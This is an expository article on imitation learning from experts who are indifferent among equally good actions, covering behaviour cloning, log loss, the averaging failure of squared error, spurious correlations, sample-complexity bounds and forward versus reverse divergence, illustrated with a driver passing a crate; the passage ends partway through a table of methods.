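# Imitation learning from experts who are indifferent among several optimal actions

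## What it means to learn from an expert who is indifferent

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a system learns to act from records of an expert who acts well. The expert may be a person, several people or another computer program. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual reason for this approach, which is that showing a robot a task can be easier and safer than programming it or writing a formula that scores every possible behaviour.

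When several actions are equally good, the expert still has to take one, and the record then holds an arbitrary choice that looks exactly like a considered one. Suppose a driver on a wide, empty road comes to a crate in the middle. Both sides have the same amount of room, and neither way is longer. She passes on the left, and a camera and a steering sensor record it.

The state is the situation as the learner observes it, which here is the camera's picture of the road. Passing left and passing right are actions. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, in each state, so "always pass left" and "toss a coin" are both policies. The reward is a number that measures how good an action is in a state. For example, passing safely on either side might have a reward of 1 and hitting the crate a reward of 0. The learner usually receives demonstrations, which are recorded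 pairs of state and action, without the rewards.

Behaviour cloning is the most direct way to use demonstrations. An engineer collects them and trains a model, such as a neural network, by supervised learning to predict the expert's recorded action in each state. *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) sets out the standard form, in which training looks for the policy π that maximises the sum of log π(a | s) over all recorded pairs of state s and action a. This is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the policy that gives the recorded actions the highest probability. The formula does not include the reward, so "left" enters the data as the correct label for that picture of the road, even though "right" would have done just as well. A policy that can output only one steering angle may average the two and head for the crate.

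Joshi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations*, give the exact definition of what the label leaves out. In the notation used here, the optimal set of a state s is

$$\sigma(s) = \arg\max_{a} r(s,a),$$

that is, all the actions whose reward r is the highest available in that state. A tie is a state whose optimal set holds more than one action. At the crate the optimal set is {left, right}. It can be far larger. Joshi and colleagues have in mind language models that learn from expert-written answers, where the state is a question and the action is a whole answer, and a mathematics question can have millions of correct solutions that differ in approach, wording or punctuation.

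An expert is optimal when it puts all of its probability on actions in the optimal set, however it divides that probability among them. If passing on the left and passing on the right are equally good, a driver who always passes left is optimal, and so is one who tosses a coin. The expert may break such ties by chance, habit, convention or a cue that nobody noticed. Describing how often the expert takes each of n equally good actions requires n − 1 numbers, and the reward determines none of them.

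Exact equality is an idealisation, since on a real road one side is always a few centimetres wider. In practice, an expert is indifferent when the difference is too small for them to care about.

### What a single choice leaves open

A recording of a driver passing on the left looks the same whether she preferred the left or did not mind which side she took. Economists studied this problem long before roboticists did. Danan (2006), in *Revealed preference and indifferent selection*, uses the term "indifferent selection" for the case where a person is indifferent between two options but an observer only ever sees her take one of them. Danan distinguishes a person's tastes from her behaviour and links them by one modest assumption, that she never takes an option she likes strictly less. Under that assumption, the driver's pass on the left rules out only a strict preference for the right.

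Watching a driver repeatedly may not reveal whether she is indifferent between left and right, because an indifferent driver sees no harm in going left every time. Economic models often assume that she will sometimes go right, which Danan finds hard to justify for this reason. In one of Danan's examples, a shopper choosing between bundles of two goods always takes the bundle with more items in total, and when the totals are equal, she takes the one with more of the first good. Her choices fit three explanations. She may prefer the first good when totals are equal, she may care only about the total and use the first good to break ties, or she may be indifferent among all bundles and merely follow a rule.

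Danan takes a test for indifference from the statistician Leonard Savage, which adds a tiny bonus to the option the person passed over. Any bonus should change her choice if she was indifferent, but a small enough one should not if she had a real preference. For the driver, one could shift the crate slightly to the left and see whether she now goes right. A learner with a fixed set of recordings cannot run that experiment, though a large log with crates in slightly different places might happen to provide the same comparison.

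Imitation learning adds another limitation because it normally keeps only the action taken. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), in *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, contrast it with knowledge distillation, in which one network trains on all the probabilities another network produces. At a crossroads, the distilled network might receive an 80% probability of turning right, whereas the imitator receives only "turn right". Even the 80% would not distinguish indifference from doubt. Letting experts mark every action they would accept is a more direct remedy, and people do use the option. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) allowed laboratory subjects to choose several items from a menu, and most of those who chose consistently were indifferent between at least some items.

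### Four sources of varied actions

Suppose the log contains 100 approaches to the crate, 70 on the left and 30 on the right. This variation has at least four possible sources, so it may not mean that the expert is indifferent.

One indifferent expert could have produced all the demonstrations if she does not mind which side she takes but happens to favour the left when breaking ties. Researchers sometimes build such ties into an experiment on purpose, so they know the ties are real. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot has to push an object to a target without disturbing an obstacle in between, and the 100 demonstrations split equally between left and right. *Behavior Transformers* (2022) uses a driving simulator in which the demonstrated routes fork around two central blocks.

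Several experts with different habits can leave the same log as one expert who varies. For example, a driver who always passes left might supply 70 recordings, and another who always passes right might supply 30. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) points out that a large body of work assumes that all demonstrations come from a single, near-optimal expert, which excludes this case. Experts may also differ in their goals. In *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025), people who steered a robot by remote control differed in timing, speed and pattern of movement while pursuing the same goal; the paper treats people with different goals as a harder problem. If one driver passes right because she wants to stop at a shop on that side, no single reward describes both drivers, and neither is choosing between equally good actions.

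The expert may also have known something that the learner does not. Suppose a lorry stands beyond the crate, visible from the driver's seat but outside the camera's frame. It blocks the right-hand side on 70 days and the left on 30, and she steers to the open side. Given what she can see, only one action is optimal each day. Researchers often create this gap deliberately. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 10,000 demonstrations from a planning program that had access to the whole map of a five-metre-square workspace to train a robot that sees only a three-metre-square window. Within that window, both ways round an obstacle can look equally open, although only one of them may lead to the goal.

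The remaining source is error. The right-hand verge may be soft, in which case left is the better choice and the driver misjudged it 30 times. *Imitating the Imperfect* treats structured mistakes separately from random ones, and an error that recurs in the same way is easy to mistake for a habit. Some disturbances, such as gusts of wind the expert could not observe, reflect neither her knowledge nor her skill. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) separates these from the hidden influences on an action that she could observe.

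If the log does not identify the experts or record anything outside the camera's picture, we cannot use it to tell the four accounts apart. Each account, or any mixture of them, implies a 0.7 chance of a pass on the left given that picture. The likelihood that behaviour cloning maximises depends on the log only through the counts of left and right passes, so they all fit equally well. A thousand more recordings would make the estimate of 0.7 more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

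Formal work faces the same ambiguity. *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2022) models each demonstrator as a more or less noisy follower of one shared policy, and proves that a noisier version of the true policy can fit equally well if the estimated levels of expertise compensate for the added noise. *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes how much unseen information would be needed to make the recorded actions look optimal. A small amount makes hidden information a more plausible explanation for the actions, but does not show that it is the true one.

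The reason for the 30 passes on the right matters because each explanation calls for a different remedy. If they were errors, the learner should discard them. If they were responses to a lorry, it needs a wider camera. If they came from indifference, all 100 recordings are good, and discarding 30 of them wastes data and teaches a preference that nobody had. Some methods confuse these cases. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (2026) compared ways of screening out bad demonstrations on a task where people picked up an object from different sides. One method treated both sides as the same task, but others split the two valid variants into separate clusters, much as they separated out bad demonstrations. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* reports a related weakness in its own training, which favours policies that concentrate on few actions. This helps against noise but also penalises genuine variety.

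### Performing well and choosing alike

If both actions at the crate really are optimal, what the learner should do with the expert's 70–30 split between them depends on which of two aims the learner serves. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis observe that the field is often vague about how closely a learner should match its expert.

One aim is to perform as well as the expert. Joshi and colleagues express it through the value V of a policy, which is its average reward over the states it meets. The learner succeeds if

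$$V(\text{learner}) \ge V(\text{expert}) - \varepsilon$$

for some small tolerance ε. The other aim is to choose alike: to predict, or to reproduce, what a person would do. An oncoming car needs this if it has to forecast which side the driver will take, and so does a traffic simulation that should look like real traffic.

A policy that always passes left gets past the crate every time and earns a reward of 1, as the driver does, so it meets the first aim with ε equal to zero. It fails the second aim because it gives probability zero to passing right, which the driver does 30 times in 100. Used as a forecast, it incurs an infinite log loss the first time she passes right, while a policy that assigns 70% to left and 30% to right has an average log loss of about 0.61. In a simulator built on the always-left policy, drivers would never pass on the right.

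Accuracy does not detect this failure. If the learner scores a point whenever its action matches that of the driver, who goes left 70% of the time, a policy that always goes left scores 70%. A policy that goes left at random 70% of the time scores only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), even though it behaves more like the driver. To judge whether a learner chooses as the driver does, one has to compare their action probabilities rather than count matches.

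Joshi and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the learner's loss in value relative to the expert is at most the total variation distance between the two policies' behaviour, a measure of how far their probabilities differ. A learner that copies the expert's probabilities exactly therefore performs equally well. However, a learner can perform as well as the expert without being able to learn those probabilities. If every answer to every question is correct, a learner performs perfectly without any data, yet it cannot learn from any amount of data how a particular expert picks answers to questions it has not seen.

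That guarantee requires the reward to depend only on what the learner can observe. Suppose the driver was in fact steering round a lorry that the learner could not see. Always going left would then be wrong on 30 days in 100. A policy that randomly goes left 70% of the time and right 30% would be wrong on 42, because it matches how often she chose each side but not the days on which she chose it.

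Researchers disagree about what a learner should take from an expert's choices among equally good actions. One view is that it should copy how often the expert takes each action, which is the aim of maximum likelihood. Joshi and colleagues argue that for most question-answering, the learner can choose any optimal action and need not match the expert's frequencies. A third view is that the learner should infer the expert's values and a rule that turns them into choices. The best-known way to look for those values is inverse reinforcement learning, which Gammelli and colleagues describe as inferring a reward from demonstrations. They warn that many different rewards can lead to the same optimal policy.

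## How cloning turns an arbitrary choice into a rule

Maximum likelihood is easiest to follow when the learner keeps a table with one row per state, listing the probability of each action. Each row affects only the likelihood of the actions recorded in that state, so we can fit each row separately.

Suppose a state appears $n$ times in the log and the expert took action $a$ on $n_a$ of those occasions. The learner needs probabilities $p_a$ that add up to 1 and make

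$$\sum_a n_a \log p_a$$

as large as possible. Moving a sliver of probability from action $b$ to action $a$ raises this sum at the rate $n_a/p_a$ and lowers it at the rate $n_b/p_b$. At the maximum no such move helps, so $n_a/p_a$ must be the same for every recorded action. Because the probabilities add up to 1, that common ratio is $n$, which gives

$$p_a = \frac{n_a}{n}.$$

The clone gives each action a probability equal to its share of the recorded choices in that state. The driver passed the crate on the left 70 times in 100, so the clone goes left with probability 0.7. Xu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Adversarial Imitation Learning in Small Sample Regime*, give the same solution and assign equal probabilities to all actions in states that the log does not contain. The equal probabilities are a convention, since what the learner does in those states does not affect the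 likelihood.

The clone gives probability zero to any action the expert never took in a state, whether the action was bad or merely not chosen. If the only recording shows the expert passing the crate on the left, the clone gives probability zero to both passing on the right and driving into the crate. An engineer could avoid the zeros by adding one imaginary recording of each action, but the clone would then go left with probability 1/2, go right with probability 1/4 and hit the crate with probability 1/4. Going right and hitting the crate have the same count, so the clone can't use the counts to make one more likely than the other.

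### A coin toss in a thousand states

Suppose an expert meets 1,000 crates on 1,000 different roads and tosses a fair coin at each to choose an action. If the log contains each state once, every row of the table has one recorded action with a share of 100%. The clone therefore gives that action probability 1 in every recorded state, which turns each random choice into a fixed rule.

The clone is a perfect maximum-likelihood fit, with zero log loss on its training data. The expert's true policy, 50% each way, has a log loss of about 0.69 per recording on the same data. When the expert drives the same roads again, she departs from the clone's rule at about 500 crates, and the clone's log loss is infinite at each of them.

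The more often a state appears in the log, the less likely the log is to show only one of its two optimal actions. If the expert chooses by a fair coin toss and the state appears $n$ times, the first toss can land either way and the other $n-1$ must match it, so the chance that only one action appears is $2^{1-n}$. With repeated visits, this chance is higher for an expert who favours one action. For the driver who goes left 70% of the time, it is $0.7^n + 0.3^n$.

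| Visits to each state | One-sided record, fair coin | One-sided record, 70–30 driver |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 58% |
| 3 | 25% | 37% |
| 5 | 6% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 3% |

With three visits per state, the clone of the coin-tosser is still deterministic at about 250 of the 1,000 crates. At the other 750, it goes left with probability one third or two thirds, because three visits cannot split evenly.

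With one visit per state, the clone and the expert each go left at about 500 crates, give or take roughly 16. A researcher who compares their totals over the whole route will therefore find no difference. To see one, the researcher can bring both back to the same crate many times. The expert will go each way about half the time, while the clone will always go the same way. The researcher can also train a second clone on a second log from the same roads, and the two clones will disagree at about 500 crates.

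Neural networks can behave in the same way on inputs they have never seen. In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) relabelled a random 30% of cats as objects, then trained an image classifier to separate animals from objects until it reproduced every training label, including the wrong ones. On new photographs, the network called roughly 30% of cats objects, and its answers for other animals were largely unaffected. It gave each photograph a single definite answer, so the noise rate reappeared only across cats as a group. The best response to such labels would have been to call every cat an animal. Nakkiran and Bansal also conjecture that two such networks, trained separately on samples from the same source, agree about as often as each is right. The two clones of the coin-tosser fit this pattern, since each predicts her next toss correctly half the time and they agree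 half the time.

False certainty does not reduce a tabular learner's average reward. In the crate example, this is because both sides are optimal. The *Supplement for “Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning”* proves that the same is true when the expert's varied actions differ in value. It compares a policy that chooses each action as often as it was recorded in that state with one that always repeats the first action recorded there. Averaged over the logs the expert might have produced, the two policies earn the same reward, but the second no longer resembles the expert.

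### Why squared error steers into the crate

For an action such as a steering angle, many policies output a single number per state. Training these policies usually minimises squared error, while policies that output probabilities more often use log loss, as *How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes. Ties between optimal actions cause a different kind of failure with squared error.

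Let +1 stand for steering left around the crate, −1 for steering right and 0 for driving straight on. If the recordings split evenly, a policy that outputs $c$ has an average squared error of

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(c-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(c+1)^2 = c^2 + 1,$$

which is smallest at $c = 0$. The best policy by this measure drives into the crate. Its error is 1, whereas a policy that passes cleanly on the left has an error of 2, because it is exactly right half the time and off by two units the other half.

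The same thing happens with any set of recorded actions $a_1, \dots, a_n$. Write $\bar a$ for their mean. Expanding the square around the mean gives

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (c-a_i)^2 = (c-\bar a)^2 + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2,$$

since the cross term contains the sum of the deviations from the mean, which is zero. The last term is the spread of the recordings and does not depend on $c$. The error is therefore smallest when $c$ equals the mean. For the driver who goes left 70 times in 100, the mean is 0.4, so the policy turns left less than half as hard as she ever did and probably clips the crate.

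More recordings do not help here, because they only bring the output closer to the true mean. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) describes that mean as what a regression policy predicts in the limit of infinite data.

Whether averaging does harm depends on the shape of the optimal set. If every speed between 40 and 50 kilometres per hour is optimal on an empty road, the average of the speeds the expert chose is optimal too. Averaging is dangerous in the crate example because the optimal set has a gap in the middle, and the mean lies in that gap.

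Minimising squared error is equivalent to maximum likelihood under the assumption that the expert's actions follow a bell curve of fixed width around the policy's output. Letting the model learn the width as well does not solve the problem, because a bell curve has only one peak. If the expert's steering angles are split evenly between +1 and −1, the best-fitting curve has its centre at 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the angle with the highest density is straight ahead, where the expert never went.

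Minimizing absolute error instead gives the median action. For the 70–30 driver the median is +1, so the policy always passes on the left. With an even split, every output from −1 to +1 has the same average absolute error, so an output that causes a collision has the same loss as one that passes cleanly.

*Behavioral Cloning Breaks in Predictable Ways (and What Helps)* shows the averaging in toy experiments on a simulated path. The expert takes either a high route or a low one, and a small network trained with squared error first runs down the middle, then drifts towards one of them. A deeper network can stay with one route for longer, but which one it follows can change between runs. According to the post, the random starting point of training noticeably affects the results, so these runs illustrate the derivation but are weak evidence of how often the problem arises in real systems.

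### What a network does with choices it sees once

Averaging happens only when the log contains conflicting actions for the same state, or for states the model cannot tell apart. But a camera almost never records the same picture twice. Ten approaches to the crate produce ten images with different shadows, clouds and parked cars. A large network can tell them all apart, so in effect each state occurs once, as in the coin-toss example. A regression policy can then output +1 for one image and −1 for a very similar one. Pan and colleagues report this kind of sharp switching in robot benchmarks.

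To fit the ten recordings, the network has to find something in the images that separates the left passes from the right ones. If the driver was indifferent, only an irrelevant feature can do this, and one probably will. Suppose the network can detect 1,000 yes-or-no features of the scene, such as whether a cloud covers the sun. Each is present half the time, and none has any connection to her choice or to the other features. The chance that a given feature is present in every left pass and absent in every right pass, or the reverse, is $2^{1-10}$, or about 0.2%. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 features fits this pattern is about 86%. A real image has far more than 1,000 features, and a network can combine them.

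So the clone may learn to pass on the left when the sun is out. This does no harm at the crate, because left and right are equally good there in any weather. But the network may apply the same association where one side is worse, for instance when a cyclist is on the left.

A robot experiment in *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) shows how strong such an association can be. The robot had to pull a book from a shelf either horizontally or vertically, depending on whether another book lay on top. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each appeared more often with a particular background colour. In tests against the white background, which had mostly accompanied horizontal pulls, the policy succeeded only 44% of the time. It often pulled horizontally when another book lay on top, and that book fell. A method called Cupid then identified the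 demonstrations causing the failures, which were horizontal pulls against white, and success rose to 84% after the researchers rebalanced the data.

These demonstrations contained no ties, because the stacked book determined which movement was correct. The policy often followed the background even though the reason for the choice was in view. This result is more worrying when the expert is indifferent, because then there is no such reason to find and only incidental features remain.

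High accuracy on the training data does not rule this out. In an example from *CIVIL* (2025), a robot learning to pick up a cup near a bowl may locate the cup by looking at the bowl. It will still grasp the cup correctly in every training example as long as the two keep the same relative positions. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) describes the same problem in robots that follow spoken or written instructions, where the appearance of a scene can determine what the robot does and the instruction can have little influence. According to the paper, more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation. For the driver, that would mean recordings of both left and right passes in each kind of weather, sun and cloud. Removing the misleading input can also help, though a camera view that misleads in one task may be necessary in another.

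Some networks come close to looking up the nearest recording. *Demystifying Diffusion Policies* (He, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied policies that refine random noise step by step into a sequence of actions and are typically trained on only 50 to 200 demonstrations. The team recorded one demonstration of grasping a cup at each of 30 positions, then placed the cup between those positions. The policy replayed one of the neighbouring movements almost exactly instead of blending them, and it replayed a training sequence even when the camera saw a picture of a cat or a dog. The team used a single demonstration per position to keep multiple valid actions out of the experiment, so it tests memory, not the handling of ties. But if a policy that works like this learned from the coin-tosser, it would pass each new crate on the side recorded for the most similar-looking old crate.

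Memorising arbitrary choices also uses up a network's capacity. If the 1,000 crates are ordered by some measurable property, such as the width of the road, the rule "always pass left" stays the same throughout, but the recorded coin tosses switch sides about 500 times, and no shorter description reproduces them. *Learning Hard Optimization Problems* (Kotary, Fioretto and Van Hentenryck, 2021) uses a theorem about networks built from straight-line pieces to show how much capacity this takes. A network with one hidden layer needs at least $p/2 - 1$ units to represent a function with $p$ pieces. Five hundred switches make about 1,000 pieces, counting the flat stretches and the steep ramps between them, so the network needs about 500 units to store the arbitrary choices.

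Kotary and colleagues measured the effect with computer programs as the experts. In one test, a neural network learned to set the output of power stations at the lowest cost. The researchers duplicated some generators so that several settings met the same demand at the same cost. They built one training set by picking among these settings arbitrarily and another by breaking the ties consistently. On a model of the French grid, the cost of the network's solutions differed from the optimum by 20.1% after training on the arbitrary picks, compared with 0.83% after training on the consistent ones.

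A second test, on factory scheduling, used a training set in which each solution stayed as close as possible to the solution of the neighbouring problem. For 50 jobs on 10 machines, the gap in schedule length fell from 28.5% to 4.5%. The power-grid result is cleaner evidence about ties, because the scheduling program had a time limit and some of its independent solutions may have been suboptimal. Arbitrary tie-breaking reduced performance in both tests, though it would not with a table, which can store any pattern of choices. These networks could not fit the erratic targets, and Kotary and colleagues observed that larger models still tended to smooth over them.

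Their remedy requires control over the expert, so it works for a program that an engineer can set to break ties consistently, but not for existing recordings of human drivers. Kotary and colleagues also point out that consistency is sometimes unwelcome, as in staff rosters, where similar weeks may call for different shifts.

The same problem arises when developers fine-tune language models on example answers. The state is the prompt plus the words so far, and the training target gives the recorded next word a probability of 1 and all other words 0, even where dozens of them would have been acceptable. Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, tested models from several families and found that their range of outputs narrowed after this training. They attribute this partly to the neglect of rare patterns in the examples and partly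 to the model forgetting what it had learned earlier. The model starts with a broad distribution over possible words, and fine-tuning usually stops well before it reaches the counting solution, so some of the original variety remains. But each pass over the data pulls the model further towards the one recorded answer.

### When cloning recovers the frequencies

A model trained with log loss can learn the expert's action probabilities instead of turning an arbitrary choice into a rule. This happens when the model can represent any set of probabilities and the log contains the state often enough for the recorded shares to approach the expert's true ones. If the expert chooses between two actions by flipping a fair coin, the typical error in the recorded share is 5 percentage points after 100 visits to the state and half a point after 10,000.

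A learner also does not need repeated visits if its model shares information between states. Suppose the engineer knows that the expert uses the same coin everywhere and gives the model a single probability of going left for all 1,000 crates. Although each crate appears only once, the log then amounts to 1,000 tosses of one coin, and the learner will typically estimate the probability to within about 1.6 percentage points.

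*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) gives a general guarantee of this kind. Let Π be the set of policies that the model can represent, and suppose that it is finite and contains the expert's policy. After $n$ recordings, the policy that minimises log loss satisfies

$$D_H^2 \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$. Here $D_H^2$ is the squared Hellinger distance between the behaviour of the learner and that of the expert, which is 0 when the two are identical and 2 when they never overlap.

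The guarantee depends heavily on the number of policies in Π. Suppose the probability of going left can take any of 101 values, from 0% to 100% in steps of one percentage point, and δ is 0.05. If all 1,000 states must share one value, Π contains 101 policies, and 1,000 recordings from randomly drawn states guarantee a distance of at most 0.015. If each state can have its own value, Π contains $101^{1000}$ policies and the bound rises to about 9.2, which is uninformative because the distance cannot exceed 2.

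Restricting the model works only if the restriction is true of the expert. A driver who always passes left in the morning and right in the afternoon does not choose at random, and a model with a single probability would wrongly represent her as indifferent at every crate. A real neural network lies between the two extremes. It shares information between images it treats as similar but can still memorise exceptions, and nobody considers the expert's tie-breaking when choosing how much it shares.

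Joshi and colleagues show that the frequencies of an expert's actions cannot always be learned. When they can, learning them takes more demonstrations than learning to perform well. In *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020) analysed a learner that, in each state it has seen, chooses actions in the proportions recorded in the demonstrations. Its error in the frequencies shrinks with the square root of the number of demonstrations, so halving the error takes four times as many. The upper limit on its loss of reward shrinks faster, almost in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations, even when the expert chooses at random. The learner loses reward only when it reaches a state missing from the demonstrations, because in every other state it takes an action that the expert took there.

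## The view that the learner should copy how often each action is taken

Learning how often an expert takes each action requires more data than learning to perform well, but there are good reasons to try. Because the learner aims to reproduce the driver's choices as they are, it needs no reward, and nobody has to work out what makes one way of passing the crate better than another. If the learner succeeds, it also performs as well as the expert.

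Copying also preserves unwritten conventions. Suppose two cars meet in a narrow lane. They can pass safely if both drivers swerve to their own left or both swerve to their own right, and in this town everyone swerves left. An engineer who looks only at the width of the lane will call the two sides equally good, and a learner that then chooses the right side will hit oncoming cars. Copying the local drivers avoids these collisions because the learner will also swerve left.

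There is also a safety argument. Arbital's *Against mimicry*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Its main attraction is that it never does anything the user wouldn't do. Cohen and Hutter's *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* applies this to very advanced systems. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction, so a system that took control and allowed extinction would be an extremely poor imitation of a person. This argument only requires the learner to avoid things that no human would do, so it applies equally well to an imitator that always passes crates on the left.

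### Why log loss rewards the true frequencies

Suppose the expert takes action $a$ with true probability $p_a$ and the learner gives it probability $q_a$. Over many recordings, the learner's average log loss approaches

$$-\sum_a p_a \log q_a.$$

For the 70–30 driver, this is 0.611 if the learner also uses 70–30. It rises to 0.693 for a learner that uses 50–50, and to 0.765 for one that uses 90–10. The excess over the minimum is

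$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{p_a}{q_a},$$

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly $q$ matches $p$. It cannot be negative. Since $\log x \le x-1$ for every positive $x$, we have

$$-D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_a p_a \log\frac{q_a}{p_a} \le \sum_a (q_a - p_a) \le 0,$$

where the sums run over the actions the expert takes. Equality holds only when $q$ and $p$ are the same. The remaining 0.611 reflects the driver's own unpredictability, which no learner can remove.

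A small excess loss also limits the error in each frequency. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning diffusion models, uses Pinsker's inequality to show that a divergence below $\delta$ keeps every probability within $\sqrt{\delta/2}$ of its target. So if the learner's average log loss is within 0.005 of the minimum, each of its probabilities is off by at most 5 percentage points.

Getting that close takes a lot of data, even in one state. After $n$ independent choices, the recorded share of left passes has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3/n}$. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so a margin of 5 points requires

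$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{0.05^2} \approx 323$$

choices. Halving the margin takes about 1,291. If each of 1,000 crates has its own split and the model shares nothing between them, the engineer needs about 323,000 recordings to estimate each split to within 5 points.

Copying how often the expert takes each action also requires deciding what counts as one choice. A driver who has decided to go left keeps going left, but a learner that picks a side at random ten times a second may weave about until it reaches the crate. Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023), in *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, point out that such commitment makes it hard to define an "expert policy" for a single state. Their learner predicts short sequences of actions and simple controllers that keep the robot near the intended path. They prove that its states and actions at each moment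 can then follow nearly the same distribution as the expert's, if the controllers are stable and the engineer adds suitable noise to the data. Matching the distribution of whole journeys requires stronger conditions.

### A guarantee and its price

The general guarantee from *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* limits the squared Hellinger distance between learner and expert. To calculate this distance in one state, take the square root of each action's probability under both policies, square the difference between the two roots, and add up the results:

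$$D_H^2 = \sum_a \left(\sqrt{p_a}-\sqrt{q_a}\right)^2.$$

If the driver goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, a learner that goes left 60% and right 40% has a distance of 0.011 from the driver. A learner that goes left 65% of the time, goes right 30% and hits the crate 5% has a distance of 0.051. The crate accounts for 0.05 of that, because an action the expert never takes adds its full probability to the distance.

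This is why the distance also limits the loss of reward. When the expert is optimal, the learner can lose reward only through actions the expert never takes. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, each such action costs at most 1, so the average loss cannot exceed $D_H^2$. Joshi and colleagues restate the guarantee in this form. If the finite class Π contains the expert's policy, the maximum-likelihood policy satisfies, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

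$$V(\text{expert}) - V(\text{learner}) \le D_H^2 \le \frac{6\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}.$$

With 1,000 candidate policies and δ = 0.05, about 1,270 demonstrations guarantee a loss of at most 0.05. With a million candidates, the number rises to about 2,100, because the bound depends on the logarithm of the class size. For an expert who is not optimal, the general bound is the square root of the right-hand side, and the same guarantee with 1,000 candidates requires about 25,400 demonstrations. Such an expert takes some actions that are worse than others, so getting the frequencies wrong can by itself reduce the reward.

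Random tie-breaking does not cause this slower rate. For tasks with many steps, *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* gives a bound whose slow term depends on how much the value of the expert's actions varies within a state. If the driver tosses a coin between two equally good sides, both choices have the same value, so the slow term is zero.

Ties do make learning harder by enlarging the policy class Π, which has to cover the expert's way of breaking ties as well as her skill. Joshi and colleagues count $2^k - 1$ possible policies for a state with $k$ optimal actions, if the expert might choose evenly among any non-empty subset of them. A crate with two good sides allows three policies: always left, always right and an even split. A thousand such crates allow $3^{1000}$ combinations.

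Suppose there are 1,000 hypotheses about which actions are good, each compatible with about $e^{1099}$ ways of breaking ties. The hypotheses contribute about 7 to $\log|\Pi|$, and the tie-breaking contributes about 1,099. Including the tie-breaking raises the number of demonstrations needed to guarantee a loss of at most 0.05 from about 1,270 to about 133,000, even though every way of breaking ties gets the car past every crate. Assuming only a small class of possible rewards would avoid counting the ways of breaking ties, but Joshi and colleagues show that maximum likelihood can then fail.

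*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* contains a two-step example of the same problem. The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern. A learner with only recordings has to reproduce that pattern, so it needs more demonstrations as the pattern becomes more complicated. A learner that can ask the expert for advice during training can skip the pattern and learn how to correct its position at the second step, which takes only a fixed number of attempts. The construction is artificial, as the paper acknowledges, but the driver's coin tosses resemble its first step.

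In the paper's experiments, the experts were neural networks and the learners had the same architecture, so the learner's policy class was certain to contain the expert. In a simulated walking task, the researchers also removed the expert's randomness. These tests support the theory when its assumptions hold, but nobody can be certain that a chosen network is able to represent a human driver's habits.

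If Π does not contain the expert, the bound on the distance has an extra term that more data cannot remove. Joshi and colleagues' version of this term is about 0.30 if the driver splits 70–30 and the only policy in Π splits 50–50. It is infinite if the only policy in Π always goes left.

### Two directions of mismatch

When the learner cannot match the expert, the policy it learns depends on the measure of mismatch. One such measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, depends on the order of the two policies. The forward divergence, $D(\text{expert}\,\|\,\text{learner})$, averages over the expert's actions and becomes infinite if the learner never takes an action that the expert sometimes takes. The reverse divergence, $D(\text{learner}\,\|\,\text{expert})$, averages over the learner's actions instead and becomes infinite if the learner ever takes an action that the expert never takes.

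Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019), in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, use a small choice problem that fits the crate well. The expert goes left or right with equal probability and never drives straight on. The learner has three policies to choose from: always left, always right, and a mixture that goes each way with some small probability and otherwise drives straight on. If the mixture goes left 10% of the time and right 10% of the time, the divergences are:

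| Learner's policy | Forward divergence | Reverse divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Always left | infinite | 0.69 |
| Always right | infinite | 0.69 |
| Mixture, straight on 80% of the time | 1.61 | infinite |

A learner that minimises the forward divergence chooses the mixture, which covers both of the expert's modes and hits the crate four times in five. A learner that minimises the reverse divergence chooses one safe side. If the expert goes left 70% of the time and right 30%, the learner chooses left, because the reverse divergence is 0.36 for left and 1.20 for right.

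The copycat was supposed never to do anything its user wouldn't do. Behaviour cloning uses forward divergence, which does not enforce this when the copycat cannot match the user exactly. Reverse divergence does enforce it, but the copycat then no longer matches how often the user takes each action.

Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu (2019), in *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, sort the main methods by the divergence they minimise. Several are adversarial. These methods train a classifier to distinguish the expert's states and actions from the learner's, and use reinforcement learning to train the learner to make the two harder to distinguish.

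| Method | What it compares | Divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Actions in the expert's states | Forward |
| DAgger, which asks the expert for actions in states the learner has reached | Actions in those states | Forward |
| FAIRL (adversarial) | States and actions together | Forward |
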